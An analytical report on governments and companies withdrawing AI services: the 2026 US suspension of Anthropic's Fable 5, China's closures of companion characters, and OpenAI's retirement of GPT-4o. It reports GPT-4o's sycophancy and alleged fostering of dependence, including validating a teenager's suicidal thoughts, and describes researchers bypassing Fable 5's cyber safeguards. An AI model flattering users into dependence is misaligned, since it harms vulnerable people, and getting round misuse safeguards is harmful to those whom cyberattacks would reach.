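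### When the product is free

Elasticity is calculated from percentage changes in price, so it does not work when the price is zero. In the survey for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), three quarters of American AI users had no paid subscription. The model still applies to them if it uses what Becker and colleagues call the full price, which is the money price plus inconvenience and any penalty on users. Blocking a free chatbot raises its full price because getting access then takes a quarter of an hour and perhaps a subscription to a VPN, a service that hides the user's location.

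People also use free things for purposes they barely value. A message that is worth almost nothing to the user and does some harm to others has negative social value. A small charge per message, or a short delay, could prevent much of this use with little loss to users. These measures would be less useful if the harm falls mainly on the people who value the service most, because someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for months will put up with a much higher charge or a much longer delay than someone who wants a recipe.

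*Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, reports a survey of 1,989 Americans about using AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Making a service free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. Ash and colleagues attribute the difference to stigma, which a lower price cannot remove. A charge would therefore probably deter fewer companion users than students. Because of the same stigma, people surveyed before a ban may understate how much they want an AI companion.

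### What users would lose

Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much people value access to AI. In March 2026 they asked American users whether they would accept money to give up all AI tools for a month. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random between $1 and $500. The economists used the share who accepted at each level to estimate that the average user would need $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Half of users, however, would accept about $11 or less.

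A small group accounts for the gap. Twelve per cent of users refused even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 already gives $60 per user across the whole sample, about half the average. They are the most likely to search for a reseller after a withdrawal, and most of the others might not bother.

Across all American users, the estimate is $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion in July 2026, because the number of users grew even though the value per user fell slightly. These totals measure only private value, do not subtract addiction or harm to others, and are based on what people said they would do.

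They also cover the loss of every AI tool at once. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude placed similar values on access, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. Withdrawing one chatbot while its rivals stay open would therefore cost most people much less than $124.50 a month, though someone attached to one companion could still lose a great deal.

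People's behaviour is more convincing evidence of demand than their answers to hypothetical questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Recruitment became harder because more developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. The refusals partly reflect lower pay, since METR had offered $150 an hour in its first study. Still, some developers turned down paid work to avoid doing part of it without AI.

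The work lost in an actual withdrawal is harder to measure. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 to compare developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Italian developers' coding activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by 6.4 per cent, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. Bonabi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier comparison of the four days on either side of the block found no significant overall change in output, and an improvement among less experienced developers. The loss may take weeks to appear, or may depend on how researchers measure output.

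Coding tools are much better than they were in 2023, so a block now would disrupt more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, had together raised the number of code changes by 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, because people still had to do other parts of the job. If losing the tools simply reversed these gains, developers would make about 64 per cent fewer code changes but only 23 per cent fewer releases. An estimate based on code changes alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the loss to software users.

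### Who pays for the policing

In the model, buyers of the illegal product pay for sellers' concealment through the higher price, while taxpayers pay for the police. Britain has a different arrangement for online services. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* shows that its online safety budget rose from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26, and much of that growth came from setting up a new system. The budget covers research, guidance and supervision for more than 130 priority offences, so it does not show what closing one service costs.

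Until 2026, Ofcom paid for online safety regulation largely with radio licence fees that would otherwise have gone to the government. Kendall, then the minister responsible, wrote in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025) that companies earning revenue from online services "should cover the costs of regulation". Under Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), a provider pays a fee if it earns at least £250 million a year worldwide from the regulated parts of its services, unless its related British revenue is under £10 million. All providers that owe the fee pay the same percentage of that worldwide revenue. More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year, and Ofcom sent the invoices in October 2026.

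Large companies that are easy to supervise therefore cover the cost of pursuing small ones that are harder to supervise. A foreign companion site with a few thousand British customers pays no fee. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but can collect the fine only if it finds someone who will pay.

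## Can a government switch off a popular AI service?

A government can get a hosted service switched off within hours if the company is under its jurisdiction and obeys. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to take its two newest models offline worldwide the same night. In July, new Chinese rules on AI companions led some of the country's largest chatbot apps to remove characters that some users had talked to for two years.

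Neither government had required the companies to close the services to everyone. The American order covered only foreigners, and the Chinese rules let adults have AI companions. The companies closed them to everyone anyway because they could not, or did not want to, separate permitted users and uses from forbidden ones.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

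The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The department used its export-control powers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used them this way.

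CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A location check would not have been enough, because the order barred a French engineer in California but not an American working in Paris.

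Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 the next morning. One letter had led to the models' removal from every country in about seven hours, whereas Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT applied only in Italy. Even resellers who supply foreign models to Chinese users could no longer sell access to Fable or Mythos.

Customers had no warning. The software developer Simon Willison posted Anthropic's statement on his blog with the comment "Well this is nuts" (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

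Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the approval letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed this publicly. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

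Some reports wrongly date the return to 18 June. Tech Jacks Solutions published that date but later corrected it, noting that both models were still offline on 22 June.

### Was the risk serious enough?

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, and found that they could produce the same results without any special method. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

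These tests do not fully undermine the case for the order. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. A government could reasonably worry more about what a larger gap in those safeguards might expose than about what the first one had exposed.

Anthropic replied that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that its other defences and monitoring would limit the damage if someone did. It also conceded that someone probably will find one eventually. Its reply is more reassuring if Anthropic would notice quickly, but outsiders cannot check how quickly it would.

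Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the restriction lifted. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they do, the department restricted a product whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly, but their view of the original report is unknown.

Anthropic also argued that the order was disproportionate. It said a narrow weakness should not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because people can get round every developer's safeguards to some extent. This argument is strong if the government's standard was that any bypass justifies withdrawal. But by Anthropic's account, the letter contained no explanation of the standard, so the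 government may have had a narrower one in mind.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

The suspension worked like a recall, since the product returned once its maker had corrected it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* includes this rerouting among the conditions of the return.

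The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so the correction made the product somewhat worse for ordinary programmers. McCann warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test them before a broad release
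- to tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order. Bove calls the result a "fragile truce".

There was no agreed test for deciding when the fault was fixed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure. Officials who disagreed could use the same scale to explain why.

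### Why Fable 5 is a weak test

The suspension clearly passed the availability test, because nobody could get Fable 5 from Anthropic for 19 days and the public had no downloaded copies to use instead.

Switching off Fable 5 may not have reduced how much people used AI. The service was three days old, so hardly anyone had built their work or habits around it. Opus 4.8 was still available from the same company, and most users probably went back to whatever they had been using the week before. People who lose a service they have relied on for years may behave very differently.

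The shutdown's effect on harm is also impossible to measure. The harm was in dispute from the start, and Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, so there were no known injuries to compare with the number after the shutdown. The withdrawal was also temporary, but a temporary withdrawal can succeed if it gets the fault corrected. Whether this one succeeded depends on how serious the fault was.

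### What China's companion rules ban

China's rules affected people with much stronger attachments. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has published a complete translation of the official text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The rules apply to AI services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and involve continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and similar products without such interaction.

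The clearest ban is on providers offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other service the rules cover.

For users of all ages, the rules ban content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They also ban psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers may not aim for the service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

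The hardest provision to apply bans pandering to users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. In the Japanese translation, a breach seems to require both the dependence and the damage. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes them as alternatives, which would make the ban much wider. Either way, a company has to decide when a comforting character starts to cause dependence. Just Security notes that the official safety assessment does not score emotional dependence separately.

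The text contains no general ban on companions for adults, and it encourages companionship services for older people. But providers have many duties, including identifying minors, reminding people about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use, and contacting a guardian or emergency contact when someone appears to be at risk of suicide. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must file a safety assessment. App stores must check for this assessment and can remove apps that break the rules.

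The maximum fine under these rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is tiny for a large company, and it applies only when a breach has harmed someone's life or health. The regulator's power to suspend new registrations or order a company to stop a service is a much greater threat. Companies running general-purpose assistants had far more to lose than the maker of a small companion app, which may explain why they acted first.

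### How three companies removed their characters

Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao are general-purpose chatbots that people use for tasks such as homework and office work. All three also let users create characters with their own names, personalities and ways of speaking. Some users made tutors or writing aids, while others made romantic partners or imitations of dead relatives.

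| App | Notice to users | Custom characters removed | Old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | No details reported | 30 June | No details reported |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3 or 4 July | 10 July, with other agents following on 15 July | Users could save them before the closure, then lost access |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Users could read and save them until 15 October |

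Doubao's users had twelve days' notice and another three months to save their chats. Qwen's users had about a week's notice and had to save their chats within that week, according to The Next Web (2026). Other reports give 15 July for the whole Qwen closure, and some mention a period for saving data afterwards, but The Next Web's account is more specific about which functions closed on which day. The rules require advance notice where possible but set no minimum period, so both timetables could comply.

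Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and did not mention the new rules, but the timing makes compliance the more likely explanation. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that developers did not know how to comply because the authorities had not yet published detailed standards.

*豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026), a longer Chinese report by the same journalist, adds that analysts thought the apps had too many user-made characters to review. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial value.

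The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that neither Doubao nor Qwen offered a way to move a character's accumulated memory to another product. It also says that the rules give users no right to take their data with them, which is hard to reconcile with Article 16's requirement that providers let users copy and delete their chat histories. But a saved chat history does not preserve the character, and Article 16 does not require companies to make the character work elsewhere, which is what many users wanted.

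It is also unclear how much ByteDance deleted on 15 October. The company said in its notice that it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users would no longer be able to view or recover it in Doubao. Ma and Zhang call this permanent deletion, which goes further than the notice.

### Grief, protest and attempts to rebuild

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but most may never have made a character. ByteDance last published a count in 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million characters. Some people had made several, and many characters were not companions.

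Some users were deeply attached. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) retells Associated Press reporting that Li Linlin had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a postgraduate student in Kunming said she had talked to a character from a video game for more than five hours a day and that he had helped her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

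In protest, some users uninstalled the apps or urged others to phone the companies. On 1 August, users spoke out together on the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Lv reports that some proposed real-name checks or paid access instead of closing the feature for everyone. But Just Security describes relief among parents who had worried about how much their small children used AI companions.

Many people tried to rebuild their characters elsewhere, usually with disappointing results. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, explains why. A character's behaviour depends on its written description, the underlying model, the software that selects memories from old chats, and the app's safety rules. Users can copy the description and some old conversations into a new app, but that app uses a different model and different memory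 software, so the character sounds different and remembers different things.

Chen, a woman interviewed by Sixth Tone, had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. After the closure, she tried ByteDance's companion app and paid to create another version on a different platform, but neither felt the same. Another user, Tang, had used Doubao to develop stories with characters she invented. She gave up on the replacement app because it showed advertisements and its AI easily fell out of character.

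These interviews show how painful the loss was for some people, but not how common that pain was. Journalists looked for users who were grieving, and people who barely noticed the change had little reason to join a protest or speak to a reporter. The online surveys of South African smokers had a similar bias.

### Did China's closures reduce use or harm?

Custom characters became unavailable in all three assistants, but AI companions remained available in other apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could create new characters. Maoxiang had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak of more than 6 million. Smaller companion apps also stayed open. On 13 July, the games studio miHoYo released a new AI companion, a fictional piano student, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times within a day.

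It is unknown whether people now spend less time with companions. The figures for Maoxiang date from before the closures, and Doubao's total user count is weak evidence. Casual users probably stopped at a higher rate than heavy users, but the interviews only partly fit that pattern. Chen and the student in Kunming kept looking for replacements, while Tang stopped even though she had been deeply immersed in her stories.

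Moving to another app may not make a user safer. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the rules took effect, provided only that the app "may" require age verification. The app has a restricted mode for minors with just four characters, all educational. A child can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's phone number or identity number. If minors moved from Doubao to a companion app with weak age checks, the closure could have left them with easier access to virtual partners than the rules were meant to allow.

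The effect on adults is even less clear. Chen said her chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, so losing the character might have helped her if she had not paid for another one. A user in Hebei province said she had few friends at school and that her character gave her guidance late at night. Her life became boring after it disappeared. She may have lost some support without gaining any human company.

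Research on companion apps does not settle the question. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 users in mainland China in which those more attached to their companions tended to be less lonely and have greater wellbeing. 爱范儿 describes a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, an American companion service, which found lower wellbeing among people who used it intensively for companionship, especially those with few social contacts. Both studies looked at existing users and did not randomly assign anyone to have a companion or lose one, so the results may partly reflect unhappy people turning to companions more often, or people who enjoy using them becoming more attached.

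Any measure of harm would have to include the grief that followed the closures, even for users who were better off a year later. Whether the government should take away something adults value is a separate question.

The closures had lasted three months by mid-October, but there is little evidence about what happened after ByteDance's deletion date. 爱范儿's detailed account of the aftermath refers to the deadline as "tomorrow", so it doesn't cover what followed. The companies could bring custom characters back once the authorities publish clearer standards. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that he expected China to regulate AI companions without banning them completely, much as society came to tolerate video games.

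Restoring a service later would not undo the loss for everyone. Anthropic's customers got the same model back with tighter safeguards, but if ByteDance has erased the old conversations, Doubao's users could rebuild a character only from their own screenshots and exported text.

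## Why did OpenAI's first attempt to retire GPT-4o fail and the second succeed?

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o, once the standard model in ChatGPT, from the app. In August 2025, users protested and the company brought the model back within days. In February 2026, users protested more, but OpenAI did not bring it back. No government ordered either removal. ChatGPT kept running throughout, so users lost only one model, though some had come to think of it as a friend.

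### What users valued

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people used GPT-4o only because it was the default, and they got used to its manner over that time.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the first protest, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read the posts, drew up ten codes and marked each post with every code that applied. About 27 per cent of posts described an attachment, such as friendship, comfort or grief. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as a business routine built around the model, and 6 per cent described both. Almost 59 per cent fitted none of the codes.

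One user had named the companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

The 27 per cent is a share of posts and is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few frequent posters could shift the result. Everyone in the sample had chosen to use a protest hashtag, which creates the same bias as in the interviews with grieving users in China. Lai also points out that people write public posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

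Attachment to GPT-4o extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." But such comments can't show how common the feeling was either.

### Flattery, dependence and the lawsuits

The warmth that users liked in GPT-4o was closely related to what critics called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and praise users whatever they say. Sycophancy does little damage when a user shares a poem, but it can be dangerous when the user has delusions or is thinking about suicide. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. When the company released GPT-5 in August, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements over GPT-4o.

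From September 2025, ChatGPT could also move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. People who used GPT-4o for company therefore lost some of their access to it months before its retirement. By Wu's count, about a fifth of the #keep4o posts that made a specific demand objected to this kind of interference with the model's behaviour.

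The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI that August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that GPT-4o made Raine psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it.

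Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped the Californian cases under one judge as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. A judge also refused to pause a separate federal case over a murder-suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

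State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October. Texas sued later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Retiring GPT-4o does not answer the main charge, which concerns what the company told the public and covers other products too.

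Private plaintiffs are still filing suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal group, announced three in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. It was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible in November, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered the families' appearance in court.

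### August 2025: removed without warning

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users posted petitions and testimonials within hours of GPT-4o's removal. The software developer Willison wrote at the time that people who relied on the model for life advice could experience its removal as a sudden and unpleasant loss. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

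OpenAI only partly reversed the August removal. GPT-5 remained the default, and people on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back, so the removal was permanent for most of ChatGPT's users.

### February 2026: removed with two weeks' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because its newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had asked for, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

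The announcement did not call GPT-4o unsafe, so this was not an admitted safety recall, though some people at OpenAI thought it was unsafe. Wu records that one member of the company's technical staff, known on X as roon, had called the model "insufficiently aligned" in a personal post in November and hoped it would die soon.

Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1 per cent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates how many people wanted the model. If it is a share of all users, the total includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. It also leaves out subscribers who used the model only once or twice a week. OpenAI had also reduced use by changing the default model, charging for access and sending emotional conversations to other models.

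### What developers and businesses kept

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. VentureBeat reported that API access would end in February 2026, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, repeats this. But OpenAI said in its January announcement that nothing in the API was changing "at this time".

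OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, explains the confusion. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-4o and removed them on different dates:

| Version or customer | End of access | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers | 13 February 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | 17 February 2026 | 18 November 2025 |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs only | 3 April 2026 | No date given |
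| May 2024 version (API) | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 22 April 2026 |
| August and November 2024 versions (API) | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 14 October 2026 |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date for business customers. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

The version withdrawn in February, chatgpt-4o-latest, mattered most to attached users because it gave developers the same model that people talked to in ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of its later form. In December 2026, developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o, but both date from 2024, so someone who rebuilds a companion on one of them gets an older model than the one they lost.

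OpenAI is also retiring the last API versions faster than its policy suggests. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but it is giving these versions three months and does not say why. A developer complained about the short notice on OpenAI's community forum in October, and nobody had replied by mid-November.

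### Why a software update can feel like a death

Replika, an AI companion app, went through a similar dispute in February 2023, when its maker abruptly removed erotic role-play. Users kept the app and their companion's name and appearance, but the companion now rejected advances it had previously accepted. In March, the company let only users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

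The business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They reported that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Their explanation is that users identify a companion by how it behaves, so a sudden change can make it seem to have been replaced by a stranger with the same name.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after Replika's change, and compared the reaction with the one to GPT-5. Both updates angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for its old behaviour.

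Another study asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a favourite app, a car, a video game character or a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other products, but to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet. These were predictions, so they may not match what people feel after a real loss.

A better replacement doesn't satisfy everyone, partly because some users are mourning a particular companion and want it back, while disappointed customers just want a product that works as well as the old one. OpenAI moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models, so users could open the same chat, with all its history, and get replies in a different voice.

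*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested GPT models from different generations and did not find that they differed in empathy, which complicates the complaint that the newer models were cold. Users may have noticed some other change and described it as coldness. Even if they were wrong about what had changed, the model no longer sounded familiar.

How people understand a companion also affects how they respond to losing it. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data and tried to recreate it on another service. Others saw it as part of the app and grieved as they would for a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), based on posts in five Reddit communities, found that people's experience also depended on whom they blamed for the change and how final they believed it was.

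GPT-4o's users had reason to think its removal was not final, because OpenAI still had the model and could switch it on again. Unlike people grieving a pet, they could demand that a company bring back what they had lost. The people in China who protested when chatbot apps removed their characters in July 2026 were in the same position.

Users who dislike a change can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". Lai argues that people who believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT could not leave without abandoning it, so they had to complain. In Wu's larger collection, only about 2 per cent of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. That low share is consistent with Lai's argument but does not prove it, because people who had moved to another product had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

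The way OpenAI removed the model gave campaigners a second argument, about rights. In Lai's sample, 52 per cent of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also demanded rights, choice or a say in the decision, compared with about 15 per cent of other posts. Only 31 posts used such words, so the exact difference is unreliable. Those posts were no more likely than the rest to describe losing a friend, which suggests that the lack of choice was a separate grievance and didn't just deepen users' grief.

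The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that some users were strongly attached to the model, but not that the attachment harmed them. VentureBeat describes one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. By that reasoning, any well-loved product would look dangerous if its customers defended it.

### What was different the second time

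| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Use before removal | Default model for everyone | Chosen by 0.1 per cent of users a day |
| Lawsuits over deaths | None until later that month | At least eight |
| Outcome | Back within days for paying users | Not restored |

The amount of protest does not explain the different outcomes. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and daily posting reached its highest level around the February retirement. If OpenAI had simply given way to the loudest campaign, it would have restored the model then. (An AI model sorted the posts by topic, and checks on that sorting are incomplete, but the number of posts per day does not depend on it.)

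Posts are a poor measure of commercial pressure, though. In August, every subscriber lost the model they had been using the day before, including people who only wanted to finish a piece of work. By February, most of those people had moved on. A smaller group can write more posts but cancel fewer subscriptions. Cancellation figures would show whether this happened, but none of the studies had them.

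Advance notice probably helped less than one might expect. It gave users fifteen days to finish projects and say goodbye, which users in August could not do. But posting rose quickly after the announcement, so the notice also gave campaigners time to organise. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice".

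The effect of better replacements is much harder to separate from the effect of low remaining use. OpenAI says that the August complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If users found these models warmer, some would have left GPT-4o for them. But many would have switched anyway, because GPT-5 was the default and most people don't change their settings. The people still protesting in February were not satisfied with the replacements. In 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users said it had no equivalent.

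Lawsuits may also have made OpenAI more determined to retire GPT-4o. By February 2026, plaintiffs in several cases had blamed the model for a death, and restoring it again would have been awkward to defend in court. But OpenAI retired several other models on the same day that had not prompted lawsuits, and it kept versions of GPT-4o in the API for almost another year, which suggests a more ordinary decision. Keeping the API versions does not rule out legal worries, since people are less likely to use a developer's software as a companion than ChatGPT. OpenAI's internal records could settle the question if they come out in the lawsuits.

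Nobody can say how much each of these conditions mattered, because there were only two removals and all the conditions changed between them. Low use has the most support as an explanation, since OpenAI gave it as the reason and the Replika case is consistent with it. Replika gave in to upset users, who were a large share of its customers because companionship was its main business. OpenAI did not give in in February, when the users who still wanted GPT-4o were a tiny share of its total. If this is right, users' power to reverse a withdrawal depends more on how much of the company's business they represent than on how deeply they grieve.

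It also makes the August attempt look less like a failure. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to subscribers and kept GPT-5 as the default, which turned an abrupt removal into a gradual one. The removal took 190 days, and most users changed models during that time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this.

The retirement has lasted almost ten months, and GPT-4o remains unavailable in ChatGPT. As with Fable 5, users could switch to other models from the same company, so their use of AI probably did not fall. The retirement's effect on harm is unknown. OpenAI says its newer models encourage less emotional reliance, but none of the studies of #keep4o followed individual users to see whether they became less dependent, found other support or got worse after losing the model.

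## Where do users go when a service disappears?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its users could stay in the same app and pick another model. People who lose a whole service have a harder choice. They can:

- stop using that kind of AI
- move to a legal rival, as ByteDance encouraged Doubao's users to do when it removed their characters
- reach the same service through the block, which is circumvention
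- buy access from a reseller, or use an offshore provider that ignores the rules
- run a private copy of a model on their own computer

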